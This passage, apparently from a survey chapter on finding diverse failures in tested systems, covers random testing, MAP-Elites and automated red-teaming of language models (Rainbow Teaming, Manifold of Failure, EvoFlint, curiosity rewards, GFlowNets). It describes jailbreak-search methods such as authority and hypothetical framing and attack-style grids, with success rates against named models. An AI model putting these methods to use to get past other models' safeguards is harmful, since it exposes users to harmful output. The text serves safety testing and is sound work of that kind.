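| 0.6% | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.171 |
| 0.4% | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.272 |

Random testing had the best average every time. In one illustrative run under the loosest definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures that were close together, while random testing found only 89 but they were spread over the failing area. NSGA-II found its first failure sooner, so it did well at the task its designers had in mind.

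Diversification closed about half of the gap between NSGA-II and random testing on average, but it never put NSGA-II ahead. The diversified search was significantly worse than random testing under the loosest definition, while the difference under the two stricter ones could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the comparison on a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits, where between 18% and 27% of the grid failed, random testing was significantly better under all three definitions.

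### How both results can hold

In both studies, a search that rewarded variety generally did better than a similar search that rewarded only danger. Sorokin and colleagues also included random testing, which did better still. Bartlett and colleagues did not include random testing. They chose INDAGO's genetic algorithm as the baseline because it had found failures at the highest rate in earlier experiments, but many of those failures could have been repeats, so it is unclear whether INDAGO-Nexus would produce more distinct failures than random testing.

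The studies also use different measures. Sorokin and colleagues measure how well a search covers the failing inputs, while Bartlett and colleagues count kinds of behaviour. A search can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

The failure rate probably matters most. In the parking and digit experiments, random testing found failures often enough to map them. Even under the strictest parking definition, it found ten in one run. If only one scenario in 100,000 failed, 2,000 random runs would have a 2% chance of finding any failure. The self-driving truck mentioned earlier never collided in 2,000 runs with random noise. When random testing finds nothing, even a search that returns clustered failures is an improvement.

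A tester can use the same arithmetic to decide where to start. Two thousand random runs have a 95% chance of hitting any region that covers at least 0.15% of test conditions. For regions that large, few methods do better than random testing, and adding swarm configurations takes little extra effort. Finding smaller regions takes a guided search, ideally one that rewards novelty enough to keep it from getting stuck in one region the way the hill-climbing search did.

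## How does quality-diversity search collect failures category by category?

The methods described so far spread a search by keeping its tests far apart, regardless of how they differ. In *quality-diversity search*, the tester chooses which differences matter and uses them to divide the possible tests into categories. The search then looks for the worst failure in each category. The result is a map of where the system fails, but it can only show categories the tester thought of.

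### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

Most methods of this kind build on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The tester chooses a score to maximise, such as danger, and a few *descriptors*, which are the features in which the failures should differ. Dividing each descriptor into ranges gives a grid of cells. The search runs some random tests, puts each one in the cell that matches its descriptors, and keeps only the highest-scoring test in each cell, the *elite*. It then repeats four steps:

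1. Pick a filled cell at random and take its elite.
2. Make a changed copy of that test, sometimes by combining it with another elite.
3. Run the copy, and record its score and descriptors.
4. Store the copy in the cell where it belongs if that cell is empty or the copy beats the elite there. Otherwise, discard it.

Suppose a tester searches for the driving assistant's failures on a 3-by-3 grid of sun height and manoeuvre. Danger scores run from 0 to 1, and 0.8 or more counts as a failure. The search starts with two random tests. A steady drive under a high sun scores 0.10, and a lane change under a medium sun scores 0.30.

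- Round 1: The search picks the steady drive and lowers the sun. The assistant fails with a score of 0.90, and the search stores the test because its cell is empty.
- Round 2: The search picks this failure and changes the colour of the car ahead. The assistant fails again, but with 0.88. The copy belongs in the same cell and scores lower, so the search discards it.
- Round 3: The search picks the lane change and turns it into a merge. The score is only 0.40, but the cell is empty, so the search stores the test.
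- Round 4: The search picks the merge and shortens the gap in the traffic. The assistant fails with 0.95, and this test replaces the safe merge.

| | Low sun | Medium sun | High sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady driving | 0.90 | – | 0.10 |
| Changing lane | – | 0.30 | – |
| Merging | – | 0.95 | – |

The hill-climbing search would have rejected the merge in round 3, because 0.40 is far below the 0.90 it had already reached. MAP-Elites compares the merge only with other tests in its own cell, so a safe test can survive long enough to lead to a new failure.

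The variety of failures found here depended largely on the choice of axes. If the tester had instead picked the colour of the car ahead and the type of road, low sun could have produced the elite in all nine cells.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that recognise patterns, using a grid of 512 by 512 cells. It filled more cells than random sampling, an ordinary evolutionary search or an earlier quality-diversity method. Random sampling came second, well ahead of the ordinary evolutionary search, much as it did in the parking experiments. Most elites came from a parent in a nearby cell, but their family lines often crossed large parts of the grid. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Mouret and Clune warn that the data may change.

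### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied MAP-Elites to language models. Their grid crosses ten risk categories, such as self-harm or criminal planning, with ten attack styles, such as role play or an appeal to authority. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

At each step, the search picks a stored prompt and a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the cell's risk category and once to fit its style. If the result shares too many words with the original, the search drops it. Otherwise, a judge model compares the target's reply to the new prompt with its reply to the prompt already in the cell. The judge votes several times, with the replies in both orders, and the search stores the prompt that drew the more harmful reply in the cell.

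Choosing the destination first removes the need to classify the new prompt, which avoids classification errors. But it also means that nothing checks whether the prompt uses the style its cell is named after.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared replies in pairs for two reasons. Language models' judgments match people's more often when the models compare two replies than when they grade one. Also, once a prompt gets the top score on a fixed scale, a better prompt can't score any higher, so the search can't identify it as an improvement.

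After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch or changed prompts only within their own cells, so borrowing from other cells helped.

The researchers then trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse prompts from 12 of these searches. On prompts from three other searches, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. The old prompts were a poor test of the retraining because the earlier searches had adapted them to the original model.

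These models are now old, but the method has spread. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that the method helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. *T-MAP* (2026) applies the same two axes to agents that can use software tools, and its judge checks whether the agent's actions achieved the harmful goal.

### Many prompts per cell

When a cell can hold only one prompt, keeping a new prompt means discarding the old one. The grid then shows only one weakness per cell, even if the search found two. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) therefore lets each cell keep every prompt that scores above a threshold.

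Pairwise judging would be slow with so many prompts, because comparing 20 new prompts with 100 stored ones takes 2,000 judgements, while scoring the new prompts separately takes 20. Dang and colleagues score each new prompt by the probability that a judge model calls the reply unsafe, and keep those that score above 0.6. But a search can learn to exploit a scorer's quirks, which Samvelyan and colleagues wanted pairwise comparison to prevent.

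Against Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 prompts on average and Rainbow Teaming collected 100. The difference is mostly due to the storage rule, because Rainbow Teaming keeps only one prompt in each of its 100 cells. Dang and colleagues measured diversity only for a version of RainbowPlus that keeps the best prompt in each cell, which scored 0.84, the same as Rainbow Teaming. It is therefore unclear how many of the other 10,000 or so prompts are near-duplicates.

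The difference in success rates is also hard to interpret. With one set of starting prompts, the best-per-cell version reached 95.55% against Ministral-8B, while Rainbow Teaming reached 54.36%. But Rainbow Teaming reached only 36–47% against Llama 3.1 8B in these experiments, far below the 92% its inventors reported for the similar Llama 3 8B. Dang and colleagues used half as many steps as the original experiments and a rewriting model with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, which may have weakened the older method. RainbowPlus was faster against two of the four models and slower against the other two.

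### "Manifold of Failure"

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses MAP-Elites to compare how different models fail. It sorts prompts along two axes: *indirectness*, which runs from a plain request to a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one, and *authority framing*, which runs from no claim of authority to presenting the prompt's author as an expert or administrator. A language model rates each prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes. Dividing each axis into 25 ranges gives 625 cells.

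The search started with 100 varied prompts and sent 15,000 queries to each model. Half of the changes to prompts moved them along one of the two axes, and the rest included paraphrasing, swapping nouns and combining two prompts. Two judge models rated each reply for ten kinds of harm, and the highest rating became the prompt's score. Cells that scored above 0.5 counted as vulnerable.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
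|---|---|---|---|
| Filled cells | 394 (63%) | 227 (36%) | 452 (72%) |
| Vulnerable cells | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Mean score of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| QD-score | 366.9 | 165.8 | 213.2 |

Llama-3-8B failed in almost every cell the search filled. GPT-OSS-20B's failures clustered among fairly direct requests with little or moderate authority, and among prompts that claimed the most authority. GPT-5-Mini had no vulnerable cells, yet its QD-score is higher than GPT-OSS-20B's because the search filled twice as many cells. (The paper's text wrongly calls GPT-5-Mini's QD-score the lowest.) Ranking the models by QD-score alone would therefore make GPT-5-Mini look more vulnerable than GPT-OSS-20B.

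GPT-5-Mini's scores peaked at exactly 0.50 with every search method. This may come from the scoring. According to the settings Munshi and colleagues report, the judges' votes on whether a reply is unsafe make up half the score, and a probability makes up the other half. If no judge votes "unsafe", the votes contribute nothing and the score can't rise above 0.50. Munshi and colleagues instead take this "hard ceiling" as a sign of a stronger kind of safety training.

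A mean of 0.47 would then require a probability of about 0.94. That is strange for replies that the judges consider safe, unless the probability measures how sure the judges are of their verdict. Another method's scores against GPT-OSS-20B also peaked at exactly 0.50. GPT-5-Mini may well be the safest of the three models, but its score of 0.47 doesn't necessarily mean that its replies were moderately harmful.

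#### The effect of authority

On maps of all three models, the scores change abruptly at certain levels of authority. For Llama-3-8B, narrow bands of lower scores appear at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. Munshi and colleagues suggest that models recognise authority in discrete steps.

The bands may instead be an artifact of the rating method. A language model that rates prompts from 0 to 1 will probably favour round values such as 0.35 and 0.40. Each cell is 0.04 wide, so the row from 0.36 up to, but not including, 0.40 contains no such value and would stay almost empty. The same is true of the rows that start at 0.16, 0.56 and 0.76. Three of these four rows lie next to the reported bands. A histogram of the raw ratings would show whether the bands come from the tested models or from the rating method.

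#### Comparison with other searches

The researchers gave four other methods the same number of queries. PAIR uses a language model to revise a prompt after each refusal, while TAP explores several revisions at once and drops the weak ones. GCG adds a string of characters that it optimises to stop the model from refusing. The fourth method is random sampling. The table gives the number of vulnerable cells, with coverage in brackets.

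| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 370 (63.0%) | 146 (36.3%) |
| PAIR | 291 (61.4%) | 73 (63.2%) |
| TAP | 255 (41.8%) | 68 (25.6%) |
| GCG | 173 (7.2%) | 0 (34.7%) |
| Random sampling | 30 (5.3%) | 3 (0.8%) |

The paper reports 7.2% coverage and 173 vulnerable cells for GCG against Llama-3-8B. These figures can't both be right, because 7.2% coverage means only 45 filled cells, and even three runs of 45 would total only 135. The paper also gives two coverage figures for random sampling against GPT-5-Mini, 9.01% in one table and 4.96% in another.

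The comparison with PAIR doesn't depend on these figures. MAP-Elites found 27% more vulnerable cells than PAIR in Llama-3-8B and twice as many in GPT-OSS-20B, which is an advantage if the cells matter. But PAIR covered nearly as much of the grid as MAP-Elites for one model and far more for the other, even though it isn't designed to fill a grid.

#### Failures that several models share

In an appendix, Munshi and colleagues report shorter searches of 3,000 queries on five more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. All five models failed in 28 cells, and one to four of them failed in another 165. The researchers also report that no model failed in 296 cells, which leaves 136 of the 625 cells unaccounted for.

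Any two of the five archives shared between 48% and 69% of their combined cells. Two random sets of about 150 cells, roughly the size of these archives, would share about 14%. The overlap could reflect weaknesses the models share, but the searches also used the same set-up and the same ways of changing prompts, so they would tend to visit the same cells whatever the model.

Some of these maps also varied widely from run to run. Over three runs, the number of vulnerable cells for Mistral Large 3 averaged 146, with a standard deviation of 77. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 85, with a standard deviation of about 1.

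### Who chooses the axes?

A grid can separate failures only along axes the tester chose in advance. Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. both list this as a limit of their methods. If a model's refusals fail in one language, a grid of risks and styles may scatter the failures over dozens of cells without showing that they share a language.

The axes are sometimes obvious, though not for prompts, which have no natural coordinates. In the thesis that describes Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan also tests a program that plays a football video game, and divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. The simulator gives that position exactly, and a developer can see at a glance where the program plays badly.

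*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) offers a systematic way to choose descriptors. Several people look at a sample of tests and the system's behaviour, write down the features they notice, and rate each test on those features. They discuss any large disagreements before labelling a bigger sample. The researchers then try formulas for each feature and keep the one that correlates best with the human ratings.

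For a program that reads handwritten digits, three people labelled 630 images and identified boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation as features. Counting the light pixels measured boldness reasonably well (a correlation of 0.67), and the distance between separate strokes measured discontinuity very well (0.90). The researchers dropped smoothness because the labellers agreed closely on only 66% of the images in the pilot, and the best formula had a correlation of just 0.05 with their ratings.

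This procedure weeds out descriptors that nobody can measure. It doesn't show that the remaining ones are related to failure, since people can agree about a feature that has no effect on it. A tester could check this by calculating contrast scores for the candidate descriptors on a first batch of random tests.

DeepHyperion's results show how much the choice of axes matters. It searched for failures of a simulated self-driving car using five different pairs of descriptors. The average number of cells with failures ranged from about 10 to 53 depending on the pair, while the total number of failures varied much less, from 140 to 213. The most failing cells came from pairing two measures of how the car drove: its average distance from the centre of the lane and the variation in its steering. Comparing counts of failing cells between studies therefore means little when their grids differ.

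Software can also find the axes. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) presents DeepTheia, which extracts descriptors from a neural network trained on similar images. In a study with human participants, images from the same cell usually looked alike, so people could interpret the cells to some extent even though nobody had named the axes.

*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) keeps the risk categories but drops the styles. It searches for plans for whole conversations and stores many in each risk category. The search uses embeddings of the plans' descriptions to compare each new plan with its nearest neighbours in the same category. A plan can enter the collection by being unusual or by working better than its neighbours, so extra copies of a successful plan drop out. On a standard test set of harmful requests, the resulting attacks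 worked for 94.3% of requests against Qwen3-32B, 59.7% against GPT-5.4 and 35.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

EvoFlint can find a style that nobody listed, but what counts as new depends on the embedding. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, show how much such a choice can matter. They grouped 3,139 prompts without a grid. When they used distances between embeddings, most groups kept to one topic. Combining a model that judges whether one text implies another with a method that links prompts in chains produced a few large groups that mixed several topics.

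Shelar and Desell then used the groups to guide searches, running each version ten times with 2,000 tests per run. The highest-scoring prompts became more alike in every version, and using more groups did not reliably prevent this.

Dropping the fixed axes therefore makes the choice of descriptors harder for a developer to inspect. For safety testing, named axes seem the better starting point, provided the tester keeps every test and not just the elites. The tester can then place the same tests on a second grid with different axes without rerunning the system. If failures that looked scattered on the first grid cluster on the second, the tester has probably found a more useful descriptor.

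### What does an empty cell mean?

A cell on a map of failures may be empty because the system is safe there, but Mouret and Clune give two other possible reasons. There may be no possible test that belongs in the cell, as with a robot whose height and weight are physically incompatible, or the search may have failed to find one. They therefore measure coverage only against cells that at least one method has filled.

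For GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites left 398 cells empty, and Munshi and colleagues describe the large blank area among indirect prompts as "largely unexplored or safe". But PAIR filled 395 cells for the same model, so it must have filled at least 168 of the cells that MAP-Elites left empty. Those cells were blank because MAP-Elites didn't reach them. Finding out whether the model is safe there would require looking at PAIR's score for each cell.

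Blank cells can also make a defence look worse than it is. Munshi and colleagues put three filters in front of Llama-3-8B to change or block suspicious prompts, and argue that such filters cannot eliminate the vulnerable areas. With a filter that rewrites prompts according to written principles, the share of filled cells that were vulnerable fell only from 93.9% to 91.5%. But the number of filled cells fell from 394 to about 117, and the number of vulnerable ones from 370 to about 107. The percentage leaves out the cells that were no longer filled, which the filter may have made safe or may only have made harder for the search to reach.

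A useful remedy is to report how many tests landed in each cell. Zohdinasab and colleagues calculate the share of a cell's tests that failed, with a confidence interval. They call a cell's combination of features highly likely to cause failure only if the share is above 80% and the lower end of the interval is above 65%. With the usual 95% interval, a cell needs at least eight tests to qualify, even if every test in it failed.

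The same formula applies to cells that appear safe. After five tests without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 43%, while after 100 it is probably below 4%. These figures assume that the tests are a random sample of the cell, but a MAP-Elites search mostly produces variants of its elites. The tester should therefore add some independent random tests before calling a cell safe.

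If a blank cell looks important, the tester can also search it directly. DeepAtash, a tool in Zohdinasab's thesis, looks for varied failures with descriptor values the user chooses. The tester can also try a different search method, as the comparison with PAIR shows.

### Two cells may share one cause

If the search on the 3-by-3 grid continued, it would soon find failures in all three low-sun cells. With the merging failure, that would make four failing cells but only two causes.

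Llama-3-8B may be an extreme case of this. Munshi and colleagues call its 370 vulnerable cells distinct "niches" but also describe its map as "a single, massive attraction basin". If one weakness in the model's training makes it comply however indirect or authoritative the prompt is, all 370 cells could have the same cause. The map can't rule this out because it shows only the score at each combination of two features.

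Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) give a more general reason to expect shared causes. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, they argue that successful solutions have a lot in common, so elites from very different cells tend to lie in a small part of the search space. Samvelyan and colleagues applied the same idea in Rainbow Teaming. They expected a prompt that works for one kind of crime to work for another after small changes, and the experiments with and without borrowing supported this. The search is efficient partly because cells share weaknesses, so the number of filled cells is a poor estimate of the number of weaknesses.

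Their filter for similar prompts removes the most obvious repeats. When they switched it off, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79, as the search reused effective prompts across many cells. The filter compares only the wording of a new prompt with that of its parent, so the same trick in different words can still pass. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that such repeats can be useful, because a prompt that works in every category reveals a weakness that doesn't depend on the category.

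To look for shared causes, a tester could repair one cell at a time by training a copy of the model on that cell's failures, then running new searches in all the others. Cells that become much harder to fill probably share a cause with the repaired one. A control copy trained on unrelated refusals would help show whether the training had made the model more cautious about everything. Samvelyan and colleagues trained on prompts from the whole grid at once, so their experiment shows that the repair helped but not which cells share a cause.

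## Why do trained attackers repeat one failure, and what spreads them out?

Quality-diversity search alters stored tests one at a time. Testers can instead train a model to generate tests, rewarding it whenever a test makes the system fail. This trained attacker can produce as many new tests as they want, and it adapts to the weaknesses of the particular system. But it is prone to *mode collapse*, in which a trained generator narrows until it produces only variants of one solution. An attacker trained on the driving assistant would probably learn to lower the sun and do little else.

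### Why a reward for success leads to repetition

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The probabilities with which the model picks its outputs are its *policy*. If the policy uses attack i with probability p(i), and that attack succeeds with probability s(i), the expected reward is

Σ p(i) s(i), summed over the attacks.

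Suppose an attacker can present a harmful request as fiction, which works 30% of the time, or ask for a translation, which works 25% of the time. An even mixture works 27.5% of the time, less often than fiction alone. Training that rewards success therefore drives out the translations, although they may expose a separate weakness that developers would want to know about.

If both approaches worked equally well, every mixture of them would earn the same reward, so the reward would not restore the balance after one became more common by chance. The order of discovery also matters, because an approach that succeeds early becomes more common with each update, leaving fewer attempts in which to find another.

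Most training set-ups include a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Wang and colleagues give the standard form, in which the attacker maximises the average of

reward − λ × (distance from the original model's probabilities).

In theory, the best policy then gives each attack a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(s/λ), where s is its success rate. If fiction and translation start out equally common and λ = 0.005, fiction ends up e^10, or about 22,000, times as common as translation. A much larger λ would preserve the variety but also keep the attacker close to a model that seldom succeeds.

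### Diversity over the course of training

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other and reported that this "tends to collapse attack diversity". Chris Tava of Microsoft followed up on this result in two studies in November 2026.

In the first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours. A smaller model, the defender, answers them, and a judge model decides which attacks succeeded. A success earns r = 1 and a failure r = 0. Training then compares each attack with the other attacks on the same behaviour:

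A = (r − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16).

The update makes attacks with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If only one of the 16 attacks succeeds, its A is nearly 4, and the A of each failure is about −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all fail, A is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them. After every two attacker updates, the defender trains on up to 64 of the successful attacks, learning to refuse them. Tava ran this three times, with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates per run.

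In two of the three runs, diversity first rose, to 1.4 and 1.7 times the untrained attacker's level. By the last update, it had fallen to between 0.60 and 0.64 times that level in all three. Over the same period, the share of test behaviours for which the first attack worked rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 81%.

Part of the fall occurred because the attacks grew longer in every run, and longer texts had more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final figures were between 0.67 and 0.72.

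The attacker also came to use one style most often. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, made up 14% of successes over the first three updates and 63% over the last three. Its final share varied between runs, from 79% in one to 32% in another, where three other styles made up 17% to 30% each. Yet those two runs had lost almost the same amount of embedding diversity, so a tester who looked only at the mix of styles would have missed the repetition within each style.

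### What happens when the defender adapts

If the defender learns to refuse the attacker's most frequent attack, the attacker should have to try others. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by comparing a run in which the defender kept learning with one in which it stayed fixed. A third run halved the attacker's learning rate. Diversity is again measured relative to that of the untrained attacker.

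| | Defender learns | Defender fixed | Defender learns, slower attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker facing a fixed defender narrowed sooner, but both full-speed attackers ended up similarly narrow. Tava concludes that defender updates delayed the narrowing by about six attacker updates but didn't prevent it.

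That estimate of the delay is shaky. Diversity first fell below 0.75 at update 16 with a learning defender and at update 10 with a fixed one, but in three earlier runs with a learning defender and the same set-up, it did so at updates 10, 11 and 12. Diversity at update 12 is better evidence, since it was between 0.70 and 0.89 in all four runs with a learning defender and 0.50 with a fixed one. However, only one run used a fixed defender, and each defender update was small.

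Slower training did not solve the problem either. The slower attacker kept more diversity mainly because it had learned less. At checkpoints where 40–50% of its attacks succeeded, its diversity averaged 0.75, compared with 0.93 for the full-speed attacker with a learning defender. These averages come from only a few checkpoints.

The records of individual attacks show the narrowing in more detail. From the first update onwards, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. In the run with a learning defender, the most common four-word opening appeared in at most 16% of attacks around updates 7 to 11, but in 83–88% at the end. Late in the run, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, while the other attacks, which the attacker had almost abandoned, still succeeded 52% of the time.

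The formula for A accounts for this. An attack with a 52% chance of success does worse than average in a group where most attacks have a 62% chance, so training tends to make it less likely even though it works about half the time. Still, the study never changed the reward, so the evidence that the reward causes the narrowing is indirect.

### Two ways to crash a truck

Mode collapse also affects attackers that produce numbers instead of text. Warner and colleagues saw it in their tests of a simulated self-driving truck. Random errors in perception never made the truck crash, although a simple standard driving model collided in 40% of such runs. The researchers therefore compared two ways of finding errors that would make the truck crash. Both start from a model p(x) of how likely each sequence of errors x is. The ideal would be to draw sequences from the distribution

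p*(x) ∝ 1[collision] × p(x),

in which harmless sequences never appear and harmful ones appear in proportion to their likelihood.

*Adaptive stress testing*, the method that caused far more collisions, has a different aim. It uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that picks an error a at each time step. The attacker receives log p(a) for each step. A run that ends in a collision brings no further reward or penalty, while a run without one brings

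−α − c × (smallest distance between the vehicles).

The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. The best possible policy would therefore produce the single most likely collision every time, so the goal itself encourages repetition.

*Diffusion-based failure sampling* tries to learn the whole distribution of failures. It starts with 500 random sequences, keeps the 30% in which the vehicles came closest, and trains a diffusion model on them. A diffusion model learns to turn random numbers into new examples that resemble its training data. The method then draws new sequences from the model, keeps the most dangerous, and retrains the model on those.

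| | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 300 runs | 94.6% | 3% (nine collisions) |
| Average log-probability | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | $0.02 | $0.52 |
| Training time | 9 hours | 13 hours |

The diffusion model's collisions involved much more plausible errors, but each took over 20 times as much effort to find. Adaptive stress testing found less likely collisions even though its reward includes likelihood, probably because avoiding the large penalty for a run without a collision mattered more.

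#### What the principal components show

The researchers applied *principal component analysis* to 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing to see what the failures had in common. Each collision is represented as a list of errors, one for each time step. The analysis finds the pattern over time along which these lists differ most, then the next most important pattern at right angles to it, and so on. If the first few patterns account for most of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), each list is roughly the average list plus some amount of each of those patterns, and the failures have a simple common structure.

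The sideways errors followed much the same pattern in every collision. The errors along the direction of travel varied more, and the first three components explained only about 40% of their variance. The researchers formed the three clusters mentioned earlier by running K-means on these components. K-means returns as many clusters as the user asks for, so getting three is weak evidence about how many kinds of failure there are, especially with about 60% of the variance unexplained. Much of the unexplained variance could be random variation that had no effect on the crash.

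The researchers also converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors and replayed it. These sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested, so the patterns capture something that makes the planner fail.

#### How much can nine collisions show?

Warner and colleagues describe the diffusion model's failures as more diverse, but they applied the principal component analysis only to the other method's failures and gave no diversity score for the diffusion model's nine collisions. Even with a score, nine collisions would be too few to learn much about rare kinds of failure. A kind that makes up a tenth of the collisions this model finds has a 39% chance of not appearing in a set of nine. Only the five collisions that the truck could have avoided can be evidence of weaknesses in the planner.

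A fair test would use the same diversity measure to compare the nine diffusion-based collisions with many random sets of nine collisions from adaptive stress testing. This could at least show whether one method is far more repetitive than the other. Collecting more diffusion-based collisions would be better. At the reported rate, 300 would take about 130 hours of simulation and cost about $155, although the researchers had a limit on total simulation time.

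### Sampling in proportion to reward

Red teamers have a similar alternative to maximising success. GFlowNets, which Lee and colleagues applied to red teaming in 2025, train a generator to sample each attack x with probability

π(x) ∝ R(x),

where R(x) is its reward. In the earlier example, the attacker would use fiction 55% of the time and translation 45% of the time. This costs some success, because the attacker keeps using the weaker approach. Its average success rate would be 27.7% instead of 30%.

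Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that this helps. They compared a GFlowNet with ordinary reinforcement learning on the 154-cell grid described earlier. Across three target models, the GFlowNet filled 74–80% of the cells, while ordinary reinforcement learning filled 58–68%. Both used the same number of tests and took about 112 hours to train.

But a failure mode that covers more of the test conditions still gets more of the samples. For the driving assistant, a sampler that drew failures exactly in proportion to their likelihood would return the low-sun failure about 98% of the time. A tester would need about 120 failures for a 95% chance of seeing the merging problem. Random testing would need 3,000 tests for the same chance, because it includes tests that the assistant passes. The sampler skips those, but nearly all the failures it returns would still be repeats of the low-sun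 failure.

### Rewards for novelty

To discourage repeats directly, a tester can pay the attacker a bonus for attacks that differ from earlier ones. Hong and colleagues did this in *curiosity-driven red teaming* (2024). As Wang and colleagues describe it, one of the bonuses depends on embeddings:

bonus(x) = −Σ cos(x, x′), summed over earlier attacks x′,

where cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. Another penalises overlap in wording, measured with Self-BLEU. Each time the attacker repeats itself, the bonus for the next repeat shrinks, so even a very successful attack eventually becomes less attractive than a new one. Beutel and colleagues (2024) likewise reward attacks for differing from past attempts. Wang and colleagues say that curiosity rewards and GFlowNets both buy their diversity with a lower success rate.

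#### A bonus that helped once and failed once

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tried to build an attacker that could pursue any goal a tester describes, such as getting a model to write malware. They had a large model write specific examples of each goal and ways to disguise a request, then combined these into about 36,000 different instructions. They used the instructions to train an 8-billion-parameter attacker, with a reward that depended mainly on whether the attack succeeded.

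Training raised the success rate from 34% to 85% on goals used in training and from 21% to 29% on new goals, but it did not raise diversity. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were more varied than those of the best of the trained attackers. The difference was small, perhaps because the instructions kept supplying different examples and disguises. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones tended to be more diverse, so success and diversity need not always conflict.

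Padmakumar and colleagues then added an equally weighted reward for attacks that differed from a fixed set written by the untrained model. In one set-up, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on the training goals but more often on new ones, and its successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. In another, which had worked best without the added reward, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers could not explain the collapse.

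Two weaknesses in the bonus's design may have contributed. An attacker can earn the bonus with strange text that doesn't work as an attack. And because the comparison set never changes, the attacker could keep earning the bonus by repeating one unusual attack.

#### Paying for novelty only when the system fails

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, avoid both weaknesses. They train a questioner to ask about photographs in ways that make another model answer wrongly. Leaving out two scaling constants, the reward for a question q is

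R = (novelty of meaning + novelty of opening) × V × (1 − C) − (1 − V).

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. An unusual question therefore earns nothing unless it is valid and the model gets it wrong. The novelty terms are

novelty of meaning = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to an earlier failure on the same photo)

novelty of opening = 1 / (1 + number of earlier uses of the same first two words).

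Suppose a new question's closest match has a similarity of 0.6, and its opening has appeared nine times before. If the question draws a wrong answer, the attacker receives a reward of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the similarity were 0.95 and the opening had appeared 99 times, the reward would be only 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06.

The researchers used 1,000 photographs and removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. In the table, the failure rate is the share of valid questions that the model answered wrongly, and the last column is the entropy of the questions' openings.

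| Questioner | Failure rate | Skills covered | Variety of openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2% | 109 | 0.30 |
| Trained without novelty terms | 66.7% | 108 | 0.16 |
| Trained with novelty of meaning | 56.5% | 118 | 0.19 |
| Trained with both novelty terms | 47.6% | 126 | 0.53 |

Training without the novelty terms doubled the failure rate but covered no more skills than the untrained questioner. Much of the increase came from reusing a few question templates. Training with the full reward covered 17% more skills than training without the novelty terms, but produced 29% fewer failures per valid question. Asking four questions about each photo instead of two raised the number of skills covered to 137 and lowered the failure rate to 42.8%.

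The 126 skills are abilities that the questions called on, such as reading signs or comparing parts. The researchers counted a skill if more than 20 questions called on it, whether or not the model answered them correctly, so the count doesn't measure how many kinds of failure the questions exposed. A higher diversity score also didn't always come with more skills. When the researchers first trained the questioner on existing sets of difficult questions, its Vendi score rose from 65 to 85, but the number of skills fell from 126 to 109.

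The novelty-seeking questioners covered 11 skills that none of the simpler methods reached, but missed six that those methods did cover. The model failed less often on those six (about 28% of the time), so the reward may have steered the questioners away from areas where wrong answers were harder to get.

### Rewards for reaching chosen categories

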